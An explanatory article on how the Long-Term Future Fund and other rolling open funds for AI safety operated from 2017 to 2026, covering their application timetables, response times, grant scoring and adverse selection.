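# How the Long-Term Future Fund and other rolling open funds operate for AI safety

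## What a rolling open fund is and how the AI safety funds began

A rolling open fund accepts grant applications from anyone, at any time of year, for almost any project within a broad purpose. In AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, the best-documented such fund was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which ran from 2017 to 2026. It made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, the grantmaking programme that housed it. The average grant was a little under $43,000, roughly the cost of a workshop or several months of one researcher's time.

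The LTFF was neither open nor rolling when it began. It started inviting applications in late 2018, and in June 2021 it switched to deciding on them year-round.

### Open and targeted calls, fixed rounds and rolling applications

In an open call, the funder states a broad purpose and the applicant chooses the subject. In a targeted call, which funders often label a request for proposals, the funder specifies the subjects and asks for people to work on them. For example, a foundation that wants better tests for deceptive behaviour in AI systems can publish a targeted call for them. An open fund for reducing risks from AI might receive a proposal for such tests, along with requests to fund a podcast and a student's fees for a year.

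The choice determines whose knowledge is used to find projects. A targeted call works well when the funder already knows what is missing. EA Funds argued in 2026 that much early-stage funding starts from a funder's view of what should exist, and that taking applications from anyone also turns up projects "nobody thought to ask for". EA Funds was raising money for a new open fund at the time, and it presented this second claim as an expectation about future grants, with no count of past ones.

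A funder that uses fixed rounds sets a deadline, collects applications until then and decides on the whole batch together. A funder that uses rolling applications accepts and decides on them all year. Either timetable can go with either kind of call. For example, a request for proposals on one narrow subject can stay open indefinitely, and a fund that will consider almost anything can have three deadlines a year.

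Funders use the word "rolling" more loosely than this. In 2019 the LTFF called its applications rolling because people could apply at any time, but it answered them in batches three to four months apart. An applicant whose job ends next month cares far more about when the decision comes than when the form opens.

### The LTFF from 2017 to 2026

The fund came out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Its purpose came from longtermism, the view that making the far future go well is one of the most important moral tasks of the present. Longtermists give great weight to preventing catastrophes that would end humanity, because the loss would include all the future generations that might have lived. Many of them regard advanced AI as a likely cause of such a catastrophe.

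The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity, started the fund. Its *Introducing the EA Funds* (8 February 2017) proposed four pooled funds, for global health, animal welfare, the long-run future and building the effective altruism movement. Donors would choose a cause and leave the choice of charities to an expert. CEA hoped that many small donors acting together could have the influence of a major foundation.

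All the first managers worked for GiveWell, a charity evaluator, or Open Philanthropy, a large foundation renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy managed both the long-run future fund and the movement-building fund. CEA trusted these two organisations' judgement most, and it reasoned that their staff knew which grants Open Philanthropy was planning and could therefore see what would go unfunded. It acknowledged that this choice would give donors a narrower range of perspectives.

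The arrangement produced few grants at first. By July 2018 the LTFF had announced only one, for about $14,000, and had more than $1 million unspent. Beckstead had told donors that spring that he rarely considered unsolicited proposals. He lacked the time to vet small new projects, he thought badly vetted ones could do harm, and he could make most of the grants he wanted through Open Philanthropy.

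When Beckstead spent the balance that summer, he gave it to organisations already well known in the movement. EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018) lists grants of $488,994 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe, and $174,021 to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. CEA itself received $162,537 from the LTFF, and 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, received $91,450. Donors could have given to any of the four directly, but the fund added Beckstead's judgement about how to divide the money.

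That autumn the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) replaced Beckstead with a team of five, chaired by the entrepreneur Matt Fallshaw, and kept him on as an adviser. CEA expected a team to spend more hours finding and vetting grants and to reach more of the community through its members' personal networks. It also scheduled three payouts a year, in November, February and June.

The new managers immediately invited applications and received more than 50 from smaller projects, despite a very short window. EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) reports that they paid out $95,500. Of this, $45,500 went to a summer school, a forecasting platform and a one-day meeting beside a large machine-learning conference, and the rest went to MIRI and Ought, another AI research non-profit. The managers saw about $250,000 in requests from small projects that they would have been interested in funding, and they estimated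 that they could find about $800,000 worth a year.

The following spring, the balance shifted further away from organizations. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) describes a round that paid out $875,150, of which MIRI, CFAR and Ought received $250,000. The other 71% went to individuals and small projects, including $39,000 to Robert Miles for videos about AI alignment and $10,000 to one person who wanted to study machine learning before starting a doctorate. An unexpected donation played a part in this. About $715,000, equal to roughly four-fifths of the round's payout, arrived after the first application window closed, so the managers reopened applications for two weeks.

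Matt Wage, one of the five, became chair in the summer of 2019 (Centre for Effective Altruism, *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)*, 2019). The fund then ran three rounds a year, each of which received about 50 applications (211 in all of 2020) and paid out about $450,000 on average.

Asya Bergal became chair in February 2021. Her first round still followed the old pattern. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) reported 27 grants worth $1,650,795, more than the $1.4 million spent in all of 2020. The managers thought they could spend between $3 million and $8 million in 2021. They had also begun to invite "guest managers", who evaluated applications for a limited time under supervision.

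At the start of that year, EA Funds still planned to award grants in rounds. It published deadlines running to October 2022 and lowered its minimum grant from $10,000 to $1,000. On 17 June 2021, four days after the second deadline, Jonas Vollmer of EA Funds announced in *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime! (LTFF & EAIF only)* (Jonas_, 2021) that the LTFF and its sister fund for movement-building would drop rounds, a change Bergal had pushed for. People could now apply at any time for $1,000 to $500,000, or occasionally more. The Animal Welfare Fund kept its rounds. Applications to the LTFF rose to 878 in the year to March 2023.

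Caleb Parikh, the project lead of EA Funds, later took charge of the fund. Its stated scope stayed broad throughout, and its description on Manifund while he was temporary manager covered work on pandemics, nuclear conflict and institutional reform as well as AI. In practice, by 2026 its grants had gone mostly to work on AI risk for several years, as the managers acknowledged in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

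There they announced that they were stepping back and that the fund would close, because donors had given to it trusting their judgement in particular. *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, the EA Funds notice that replaced the fund's home page, attributes the decision to EA Funds. Both accounts can be true, since EA Funds agreed with the outgoing team to close the fund and start a new one under a different name.

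### Who paid, and who was legally responsible

The LTFF had no endowment and depended on donations from a few large donors and from small donors who gave through a website. Its managers sometimes applied for grants to the fund. In early 2021, EA Funds reported, they asked the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder in the field, for between $1 million and $1.5 million. Donors could not assume that a large foundation would fill any gap. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (calebp, Robinson and Howie, 2025) reports that by 2025 Open Philanthropy was paying for EA Funds' staff and administration but for none of its grants.

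The fund was never a separate charity either. A larger charity held the donations, restricted them to the LTFF's grants, carried out the legal checks and paid the grantees. Formally, the fund managers only recommended grants, and the charity could refuse them. In 2019 CEA, the charity at the time, refused a $20,000 grant for work on preventing burnout. The first version did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. When the managers recommended a revised version, CEA judged it outside the fund's historical scope, and a private donor paid instead, as EA Funds recorded.

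That larger charity is hard to identify because the name Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has referred to both a project and the legal entity containing it. CEA founded EA Funds in 2017 and ran it as part of a single project until 2020, when the two separated to focus on their own work. Both stayed within the same legal entity, which was called CEA until 2022 and then became Effective Ventures. When Effective Ventures began to wind down, the two projects chose to leave as one organisation called CEA, with a target date of 1 July 2025. CEA later listed the merger among its results for 2025.

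calebp and colleagues gave a practical reason for joining forces. EA Funds had an annual turnover of at least $10 million and made grants across several countries under complicated rules, but it had only two full-time employees. Most of the people who evaluated grants were part-time contractors. A small open fund can do without a large staff of its own only if some other organisation supplies the lawyers and accountants.

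### The neighbouring funds and their terms in late 2026

Six other funders and platforms appear often in the LTFF's history or took over parts of its work.

- The Transformative AI Fund is the successor that EA Funds launched in 2026, with full-time staff in place of part-time managers.
- The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, or ARM Fund, makes grants for AI safety, and some of the LTFF's managers planned to continue part-time grantmaking there.
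- Manifund is a website on which projects seek money from donors and from regrantors, people who have a budget to give away at their own discretion.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes large sums in rounds through the S-Process, a method in which evaluators rank projects and funders choose how far to defer to each evaluator.
- Lightspeed Grants was an earlier programme that used the same method.
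- Lightcone Commons is a platform that Oliver Habryka, a long-serving LTFF manager, started in 2026, also on the S-Process.

The table places the funds whose timetables are clear by who chooses the subject and when the funder decides.

| | Open call: the applicant chooses the subject | Targeted call: the funder names the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Decides all year | LTFF from June 2021; Transformative AI Fund | Requests for proposals with no deadline |
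| Decides in rounds | LTFF from late 2018 to early 2021; Lightcone Commons; Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round | Survival and Flourishing Fund, theme rounds |

The LTFF of 2017 and most of 2018 has no place in the table, because it issued no call of any kind.

In late 2026, the Transformative AI Fund had the terms closest to the LTFF's. It accepted applications at any time from individuals, new organisations and existing organisations with a new project. EA Funds expected most grants to fall below $150,000 and very few to exceed $300,000. The fund would support work on pandemics or nuclear weapons only where they overlapped with AI. It began with about $1 million, enough for six grants of $150,000, so its grantmaking depended heavily on new donations. EA Funds declined to promise a response time until it had built a process it was confident in.

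Lightcone Commons had far more money. Its first round was to distribute between $15 million and $25 million from funders including Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the ARM Fund, with further rounds about every three months. It took applications continuously, and individuals, companies and organisations outside the United States could apply, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. An applicant who just missed a round could still wait about three months for an answer.

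The Survival and Flourishing Fund's deadlines for 2026 had passed by then. Granted AI (2026), a site that lists funding opportunities, gave the closing dates as 22 April for the main round, worth $14 million to $28 million, and June to July for the theme rounds, worth $2 million to $4 million each. It listed the themes as climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, so none of the fund's targeted money that year was for AI safety as such. Because only incorporated organisations could apply, a researcher working alone, the kind of applicant the LTFF had funded since its early open rounds, would have had to look to the Transformative AI Fund or Lightcone Commons.

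## Taking applications all year: what it brings in and what it does to speed

People who work alone can rarely choose when they will need money. Their training programme may end, or they may have a week to answer a job offer, when the next funding deadline is three months away. The safe choice is then to take a job. EA Funds gives this as a reason for keeping the Transformative AI Fund open all year. It argues that applicants who cannot get funding in time may start a doctorate or take a secure post, and that some projects that depend on a passing opportunity may never happen.

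In 2023, the LTFF received applications from many participants in SERI MATS, an eight-week programme that paired promising AI safety researchers with established mentors. They wanted money to continue the research they had started there. In a donation appeal by fund manager Linchuan Zhang (Linch, 2023), Oliver Habryka described these applications as highly time-sensitive and of higher quality than usual. A fund with a deadline just after the programme would have served these applicants equally well, but one with a deadline just before it would have kept them waiting for months.

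### Applying without an introduction

In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh described another benefit he wanted to preserve: people with promising early projects had a well-known place to apply at any time without an introduction. Linch made a similar case to donors, saying that an open form let the managers find projects through a formal channel, while other funders relied on people they knew.

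There is some evidence that the form reached people whom the largest funder, Open Philanthropy, did not. Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF and also worked at Open Philanthropy, estimated in a public Q&A in September 2023 that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. She pointed out that Open Philanthropy had no open application for technical AI safety work at the time, so many of these people had no other funder of that size to apply to.

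Anyone could apply, but the application form was less good at reaching people new to the field. Parikh looked at how roughly 200 applicants had heard of the fund and attributed 50–60% to the effective altruism community, meaning its online forum, local groups, events and personal connections, and less than 5% to online searches. Zhang added that the fund had received few relevant applications from outside the English-speaking world and Western Europe.

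A fixed round with a public form also lets people apply without an introduction, as long as they hear about it before the deadline. Rolling applications remove that deadline. Bergal guessed in 2023 that the switch had given the fund's impact a "pretty big boost" by bringing in projects that other funders never saw. She credited both the timing and the fund's very broad scope, and their effects are hard to separate because the LTFF was the only funder she knew of that would consider almost anything at any time.

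### What a deadline does for the evaluators

With a deadline, evaluators can see all the competing proposals before they choose. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in the first round of its Alignment Project. It shortlisted 101 of them for full applications and announced 60 grantees. The other applicants never had to write a full proposal, and staff could focus mainly on about an eighth of the applications.

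A rolling fund has to decide on each application before later ones arrive, so its managers compare each proposal with a standard. One LTFF manager described keeping a rough idea of a grant that was only just worth making and asking whether the new application was a better use of the same money. This is fair to applicants only while the standard stays the same. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues recorded in their report on the fund's grants from May 2023 to March 2024 that the funding bar rose at the end of 2022 and several more times before peaking around September 2023, so two equally good applications made a few months apart could get different answers.

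Rounds also suit people who evaluate grants alongside another job, since they can set aside a few weeks for applications and ignore them in between, but rounds don't give them more time overall. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) describes a blog's grant round that received 654 applications and funded 42. The organisers told rejected applicants that they had turned down some good ideas because they could not evaluate them in enough depth. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) reported the same difficulty at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where he advised on grants in 2024 and 2025. He worked well beyond the required hours both times and still found it impossible to investigate every promising application seriously.

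When a fund takes applications in rounds, applicants can miss the deadline. In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, Shapira (2026) urged readers to apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund before the April deadline for its main round. He was one of the people recommending grants in that round, and he worried that good projects would not hear about it.

### How the LTFF's workload grew

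The LTFF received four times as many applications in the year to March 2023 as in 2020, and made nearly eight times as many grants. The total amount granted rose from about $1.3 million to about $9.1 million.

| Period | Applications | Average per month | Grants approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (three rounds) | 211 | 18 | 34 | 16% |
| March 2022 to March 2023 (rolling) | 878 | 73 | 263 | 30% |
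| May 2023 to March 2024 (rolling) | 825 | 75 | 159 | 19% |

Rolling applications explain only part of this growth. In the second half of 2021, just after the switch, the fund averaged 35 applications a month, about double the 2020 rate. The lower minimum grant introduced that year must also have attracted some people seeking small grants. The monthly average rose to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023, though the timetable had not changed again. Some of the later increase followed the collapse in November 2022 of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors to the field. People who had expected FTX money had to look elsewhere, and the LTFF was still accepting applications.

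The number of people reading the applications did not grow at anything like this rate. The fund had about five managers at any one time, according to Linch, and Bergal reported that they generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week on it. That allows a rough estimate of how much attention each application could get:

- 5 managers × 3 hours × 52 weeks = 780 hours a year, or about 0.9 hours for each of 878 applications.
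- 5 managers × 10 hours × 52 weeks = 2,600 hours a year, or about 3 hours for each application.

If the same five people had worked the same hours in 2020, they would have had between 3.7 and 12.3 hours for each of that year's 211 applications.

Guest managers make this calculation rough. By September 2023 the fund listed five of them, enough to double its headcount temporarily. In Zhang's session, Habryka separately estimated the fund's total staffing at around 1.5 full-time equivalents. At 40 hours a week, this comes to about 3,100 hours a year, or 3.6 hours per application, slightly above the top of the range.

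Managers did not divide their time equally, because they could dismiss a hopeless application in minutes and spend longer on a better one. Zhang and colleagues counted 153 desk rejections among the 825 applications of 2023–24. If the fund had rejected the same proportion a year earlier and spent no time on those applications, the rest would still have received only about 1.1 to 3.6 hours each. In that time a manager had to read the proposal, question the applicant, check with people who knew the work and write down a judgement.

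Habryka compared this with the Open Philanthropy team that funded longtermist community-building. He thought that team made 350 to 450 grants a year with seven or eight full-time staff, while the LTFF made about 250 with 1.5. On those guesses, the LTFF made roughly three times as many grants per staff member. This overstates the LTFF's relative efficiency a little, because Open Philanthropy's grants were much larger (10 to 20 times, Zhang estimated), and larger grants deserve more checking.

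### How long applicants waited

From January 2022 to April 2023, the LTFF's median response time was 29 days. Bergal calculated a mean of 54 days over the fund's whole history but warned that this figure was very unstable. In September 2023, Zhang gave similar figures, with a median of about one month and an average of about two months.

A mean so far above the median suggests that some applicants waited far longer than the rest. Suppose ten people apply, nine hear back after 29 days, and the average for all ten is 54 days. The tenth person must have waited 279 days, more than nine months. The real delays would have been spread over more people than this, but an applicant who looked only at the median would have had no warning of them. Ryan Carey, who questioned the managers in Zhang's session, added that the average presumably included many easy decisions. If so, applicants whose cases needed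 real thought would have waited longer than the average.

In September 2023, the fund's website still said that applicants would hear back within eight weeks, and typically within four. The average wait was almost as long as the promised maximum of eight weeks (56 days). Bergal had already strengthened the warning on the form, which now said that the fund might miss applicants' deadlines and that they should apply elsewhere too. She was dismayed to learn that the eight-week promise was still on the website.

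Some applicants heard nothing for months. One who applied at the end of April 2023 reported sending two emails over the next four months and receiving neither a decision nor a reply. A member of the team apologised for the delay and for missing the emails. The fund was also temporarily holding back some grants it wanted to make because it lacked money. Another applicant had not heard about this and could only guess that their grant was one of those held back. Carey believed that applicants sometimes had to write repeatedly after the fund's deadline had passed, then wait weeks more to learn what was happening. He considered this a severe failure and suggested that donors who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy might have to look elsewhere.

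Zhang thought this criticism was fair. Parikh disagreed, saying he had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview, and pointing out that a mostly part-time team had evaluated more than 1,000 applications in 16 months. Another participant, who had long experience raising money for conventional non-profits, guessed that two months was faster than 80% of institutional funders and that three to six months was normal. Lightcone Commons says charitable grants take more than six months on average, but it gives no source, and the page advertises its own service.

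The LTFF may well have been quicker than most foundations, but that probably did not help the people it kept waiting. Applicants can plan around a four-month wait if they are told to expect it, but someone who expects an answer in four weeks and has heard nothing after four months does not know whether to keep waiting, find another funder or take a job.

A slow decision did not always stop the work. Zhang and colleagues describe an anonymous researcher who asked the LTFF for a year's stipend to study the security of new biotechnology. During the evaluation, the researcher found other funding for most of the year and asked the LTFF only for the remaining $17,000. The delay probably saved the fund money. But this researcher was well connected, and the advisers consulted on the grant thought highly of them. A newcomer would have had more trouble finding a second funder.

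### Why the answers were slow, and what Bergal proposed

Bergal took much of the blame when she announced in 2023 that she would step down as chair, but her main explanation was that the fund relied on people who had other jobs. Even conscientious managers found it hard to keep regular hours for a second job, and nobody was formally their boss. Rolling applications made this worse because each application had its own deadline, so managers had to work steadily all year instead of preparing for three busy periods as they had under the old system.

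The chair, Bergal, became a bottleneck as well. By default only one manager evaluated each application, and she gave the second opinion. She also assigned applications and tracked deadlines. Managers often left to focus on their main work, and she had to spend more time on applications handled by their inexperienced replacements. She suspected that managers had also come to enjoy the job less, because they mostly worked alone and no longer discussed grants with one another.

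The collapse of FTX then increased applications just as money became scarce. Decisions became harder because funding one good project was more likely to mean refusing another, and at least one manager was overwhelmed by dealing with the aftermath. Zhang also said that once a manager had missed one deadline, it became easier to ignore the next, and the habit could spread through the team. The fund already sent automatic reminders, so a better calendar would not have fixed this. He wanted to clear the backlog and then make people responsible for checking one another's deadlines.

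Bergal listed several possible remedies. The fund could hire more managers, appoint a full-time chair, or let several senior managers give second opinions. A bigger change would be to go back to rounds or become a collection of independent regrantors. She intended to work only on hiring and leave any restructuring to her successor. But hiring had never been easy, and she admitted she was partly responsible, because she was not convinced that people doing good research should also take on grantmaking.

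By September her view was firmer. She thought the fund should return to rounds if it could not find more full-time staff, and in particular a full-time chair, within a few months. Parikh became chair, and Zhang joined EA Funds full-time to work mainly on the LTFF. The fund kept taking applications all year, and they continued to arrive at about 75 a month.

### Response times since 2023

It is hard to tell whether these changes made the LTFF faster, because it does not appear to have published a median response time for 2024, 2025 or 2026. The nearest figure is from its sister fund for movement-building, the EA Infrastructure Fund, whose March 2024 report *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund* gives a median of 27 days. That fund had made only 41 grants in the period, and a median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, which was the LTFF's real problem.

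Newer funders have tried to keep rolling applications while limiting the work they create. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) is a call for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. It had a deadline of 23 October 2026, but the foundation assessed applications as they came in and encouraged people to apply early. The foundation expected to reply within four weeks and decide within eight, about the same times the LTFF had promised and missed. Astralis had an easier promise to keep because its call covered one subject and closed in October.

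Lightcone Commons combines the two larger changes that Bergal had suggested for the LTFF. Its evaluators work in quarterly rounds and announce their recommendations two months after each deadline. The first deadline was 23 August. According to Lightcone Commons, someone who applied that day could expect an answer around 23 October, while someone who applied a day later would wait until around 23 January. If applications arrive evenly through the year, the average wait would be three and a half months, about twice the LTFF's mean in 2023. But nobody should wait much longer than five months, and applicants can work out in advance when they will hear.

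For projects that cannot wait for the next round, funders on the platform can give chosen individuals, called grantors, a budget to spend immediately. If a grantor pays a project $10,000 and the project then wins money in the next round, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget. The grantor bears the risk that the project will be rejected. This could work well for an applicant whom a grantor already knows. A stranger with an urgent request first has to get a grantor's attention, which brings back some of the need for an introduction that the LTFF's form had removed. The platform had decided its first round by mid-November 2026.

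The Transformative AI Fund has kept the LTFF's practice of deciding on applications all year and is relying on full-time staff to make decisions faster. The fund's web page describes its funding as fast but gives no response times. When EA Funds launched the fund in August 2026, it warned that answers would take longer in the first few months while the new team tested its procedures. It promised to publish figures in a first quarterly report before the end of the year and asked people to judge the fund by those reports. As of 5 December 2026, the first report did not appear to be out.

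## Deciding on a single application

An LTFF manager usually had only a few hours to judge a project, its applicant and its budget, and had to sum up the judgement in a single score.

### From first look to payment

In the first look, a manager removed applications that had little chance. According to *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), applicants needed evidence of the skills their plan required. They also generally had to propose a project that could improve humanity's long-term prospects, or ask for help with a career in a field such as AI safety or biosecurity. A manager could check most of this in minutes.

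Between January 2022 and April 2023, the fund accepted 37.4% of all applications and 50.0% of those it did not desk-reject. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) gives corresponding rates of 19.3% and 23.7% for the following eleven months. Desk rejections therefore fell from about a quarter of applications to under a fifth, while an application that got a full evaluation became less than half as likely to succeed. The comparison is rough because the earlier rates seem to leave out some applications. The fund's monthly averages imply roughly 1,200 applications, and the 327 grants paid would be only about 28% of that total.

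The chair assigned each remaining application to one manager, the principal investigator. The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (Zhang and Parikh, August 2023) describes the next steps. The principal investigator assessed the likely benefits, drawbacks and cost, and gave a score from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average exceeded the funding bar. The bar was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, and had reached 2.9 by August because the fund was short of money.

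Suppose three managers score a proposal at 4.5, 2 and 2, for an average of 2.83. The fund would have paid for this project in June 2023 but refused it in August.

By 2023, one manager evaluated most applications and the chair checked the result, without a discussion among several managers. In his question session that September, Zhang said that two or three people usually scored an application, and Daniel Eth, a guest manager, added that the number was higher for large grants and those near the funding bar. In earlier years, more of the team took part. The five managers in 2019 combined independent votes with a discussion aimed at consensus, according to *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019). As late as spring 2021, five of the six managers scored a $35,000 grant to the independent researcher John Wentworth, and four of them gave it the maximum score.

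Approved applications then went through legal checks. The ARM Fund, which took over much of the LTFF's procedure, describes these checks in *Our grantmaking process*. Separate reviewers examine matters outside the managers' expertise, particularly charity law, and almost every approved application passes. The applicant then signs the paperwork and receives the money. Some approved LTFF grants took a long time to be paid or were never paid. Zhang and colleagues count 159 approved grants worth $6,290,550 in the eleven months they cover, of which the fund had paid 141, worth $5,363,105. The other 18 may have been awaiting payment rather than refused at legal review, since the fund's previous report also listed several approved grants that had not yet been paid.

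### What the scores measured

In principle, the scale measured impact. In the Long-Term Future Fund's December 2020 question session, a manager answering *Do the LTFF fund managers make forecasts about potential outcomes of grants?* said that a score of 0 meant zero impact. A negative score therefore meant that the project would do harm.

By 2023, Zhang and Parikh wrote, managers scoring an application generally tried to judge how likely it was to reach the bar, without explicitly estimating its value per dollar. They did not carefully score grants that were clearly above or below the bar. This saved time, because changing a score from 4 to 4.8 would rarely alter a decision, while changing one from 2.4 to 2.6 might. But it also meant that a project scored 4 was not necessarily twice as good as one scored 2, or even better than one scored 3.5.

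This caused problems when the fund used the scores for anything else. To show donors what their money would buy, Parikh ranked six months of applications by average score, and he and Zhang wrote fictional examples for budgets from $100,000 to $10 million. Zhang and Parikh acknowledged that the examples for the smallest and largest budgets came from the parts of the ranking where the scores were least reliable. Changing the bar caused a similar problem, because a manager who gave an application 2.7 in early 2022, when the bar was 2.0, had little reason to consider whether it deserved 2.9.

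Zhang described a typical applicant near the fund's threshold for funding. A student or recent graduate of a leading university asks for 6 to 12 months' salary to pursue a research idea. The applicant's mentor, a fairly prominent researcher, is excited about the idea, but the fund's managers and some of its advisers are not. The applicant has attended effective altruism events and seems more able than average, though not exceptional. Zhang thought the median such application would score just over 2.0 and a little under 2.5, so the fund would probably have accepted it in October 2022 but rejected it the next spring. A stronger track record or more signs of dedication would raise his opinion of the applicant. Evidence of deceit or recklessness would lower it, as would rumours too minor for the movement's community health team to investigate.

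### When one manager is keen and the others are not

The fund's clearest published example of a split vote is a grant of $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED), a non-profit that builds and maintains websites and other shared resources for people in AI safety. AED had built, taken over or helped to run about 15 projects, including a map of the field's organisations and a site that answers beginners' questions. Bryce Robertson was working on them full-time as a volunteer and wanted a paid role. Of the grant, $66,000 was for a year's pay for the equivalent of 1.25 full-time staff, and the rest was for software, web domains and other expenses. AED's fiscal sponsor, Ashgro, received the money on its behalf.

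The principal investigator strongly supported the grant. Two other managers examined it in detail and were not convinced it met the funding bar, which was high at the time. Habryka was excited about it, mainly because it would continue work AED's leaders had already been doing. He did not think much of any single project in the bundle, but he had heard of many people AED had helped. He also believed that good infrastructure work often consists of scattered support that is hard to see from outside. For example, an AED member known as plex had helped moderate the online community around Robert Miles's videos, which Habryka considered valuable.

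Supporters also pointed out that AED's websites had been surprisingly popular and could help newcomers find their way around the field. Some managers replied that AED had taken on too many projects and should perhaps concentrate on one. They also questioned the quality of its work and worried that people who discovered AI safety through these websites might be unimpressed with the whole field. The managers voted, and the average score passed the bar for funding.

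Zhang and colleagues connect this result with a general heuristic. The fund leaned towards paying for a project when one manager was very excited about it and the others were more neutral. The reasoning comes from hits-based giving, which accepts many failures for a few large successes. A project that could achieve something exceptional may look odd or doubtful to most people, and perhaps only one manager will know enough to see its promise. If every manager has to like a project, the fund may end up with unobjectionable proposals that excite no one.

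Averaging the scores limited the power of a manager who was keen on a project. The table shows the average score a project needs from two other managers to pass when one manager gives it the maximum of 5.

| Funding bar | The two colleagues' average must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 2.9 | 1.85 |

If "neutral" had meant a score of 0, the keen manager's project would have been rejected at every bar the fund used. The heuristic could work only if the colleagues already saw some value in the project, or if they raised their scores because someone they trusted was excited. The higher the bar, the more positive they had to be. The number of people scoring also mattered. With only the first two of the invented scores above, 4.5 and 2, the average is 3.25 and the project passes a bar of 2.9. If a third manager also gives it 2, the average falls to 2.83 and the project fails.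 Since applications near the bar tended to get more scores, an unusual project with one strong supporter could be rejected just because more people scored it.

Whether the heuristic is good depends on why the manager is excited. Sometimes the manager knows more than the others. Habryka supported AED partly because of what he had heard about people it had helped, which an application form could hardly convey. He also supported a $220,000 grant to the researcher Alexander Turner, although he had long disagreed with the direction of Turner's research. The work had produced more insight than Habryka expected, and he thought it especially important to reward someone who had shown him to be at least partly wrong. He counted the fund's grants to Turner among its best in recent years.

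Sometimes the manager already knows the applicant. A former LTFF manager wrote in 2023 that managers relied heavily on their personal networks and on other people's impressions, so applicants they had already heard of were much more likely to get money. The fund found it easy to support people from effective altruism and neighbouring communities but was less likely to notice promising people outside them. A manager who has known an applicant for years may have excellent evidence of their ability or may just like them, and the score the manager gives doesn't show which.

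The manager can also be wrong. If several people judge the same project and each makes some random error, the most enthusiastic is likely to have erred on the high side. A manager's opinion of a grant can also change with time. The first grant Zhang investigated substantially was $200,000 to three engineers building Manifold, a website for betting play money on future events. He was unsure when he recommended it and later felt very good about it. By June 2023 he was confused about its total value, because the team was performing well but funding had become scarce and the money could have done more elsewhere.

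The manager who explained the scale in 2020 had suggested testing the heuristic by checking how grants with widely differing scores turned out, which would help the fund decide whether to rely more on consensus. By 2023 this had become harder. Many applications had only one or two scores, and a gap between a 3 and a 4.5 might mean little when managers did not score such cases carefully. The AED case does not settle the question either, because Zhang and colleagues report no results for that grant, and some of its opponents worried that it might do harm rather than just be neutral.

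### Adverse selection

A funder that sees a promising project without money should ask why nobody else has paid for it. Other funders may have missed it, or they may have looked at it closely and found a serious problem. In the second case the funder faces adverse selection, meaning the projects still looking for money are disproportionately those that better-informed people turned down.

Adam Gleave, an LTFF manager, explained in 2021 that doctoral students who applied to the fund were more likely to be people whom other funders had rejected. Governments, universities and supervisors all pay for doctorates, and most of the students he would want to support could get money from them. He made an exception for Amon Elders, who received $250,000 for a doctorate on AI safety. As a foreign student in Britain after Brexit, Elders was ineligible for most of the usual funding, so his lack of it was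 weak evidence about his ability. He had five offers, including ones from Oxford and Cambridge.

In August 2023, Zhang published a set of anonymised cases, some of which he had altered or combined to protect the applicants. In one, an academic proposed a promising line of research in a field that no LTFF manager knew. Zhang consulted a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who told him that the supposedly new idea was a common line of inquiry there. In another, the applicant had already received a research grant from the fund, but had produced no results and had not explained why. In a third, a different funder told Zhang of serious doubts about a project leader's competence, in a field where mistakes could be dangerous. In others, he investigated rumours about an applicant and found credible evidence of problems such as plagiarism or faked data.

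An outside donor would see none of this in the proposal. Some donors told an LTFF manager that they had funded projects because they were confident the LTFF would fund them otherwise, and donors could act faster. The manager checked and found that the fund had already rejected several of these projects.

Most rejected projects failed because the managers thought the likely results did not justify the cost. Zhang also listed hidden reasons for some rejections, and thought the most common was that an applicant's earlier grant had produced mediocre work. He also described a case in which caution was a mistake. He began to investigate minor worries about an applicant, then learned that another funder had already funded the applicant, apparently without the same checks. He later became reasonably sure that none of his worries had come true.

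Funders can reduce adverse selection by sharing what they know, and by 2023 the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had been doing this fairly regularly for about a year. But the practice can spread mistakes. A reader of Zhang's cases objected that several of them rested on one person's opinion, in one instance an acquaintance's. If funders share such opinions privately, a single poor judgement can lead several of them to reject an applicant, who has no chance to respond. The reader thought funders should state proven misconduct publicly and judge the quality of the work themselves. Zhang partly agreed. He thought funders should not share merely that a proposal had fallen below the bar, but should share findings about an applicant's character and expert opinions that another funder could not easily obtain.

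### Projects that could do harm

The comparison between hits-based giving and venture capital fails when a project can do damage. An investor usually loses no more than the investment, as *Our grantmaking process* points out, but a bad grant can leave the world worse off than no grant. The ARM Fund's managers are most concerned about work that speeds up AI progress, which leaves less time to prepare for its dangers. They also try to avoid "safety-washing", work that makes dangerous AI look safe and encourages complacency.

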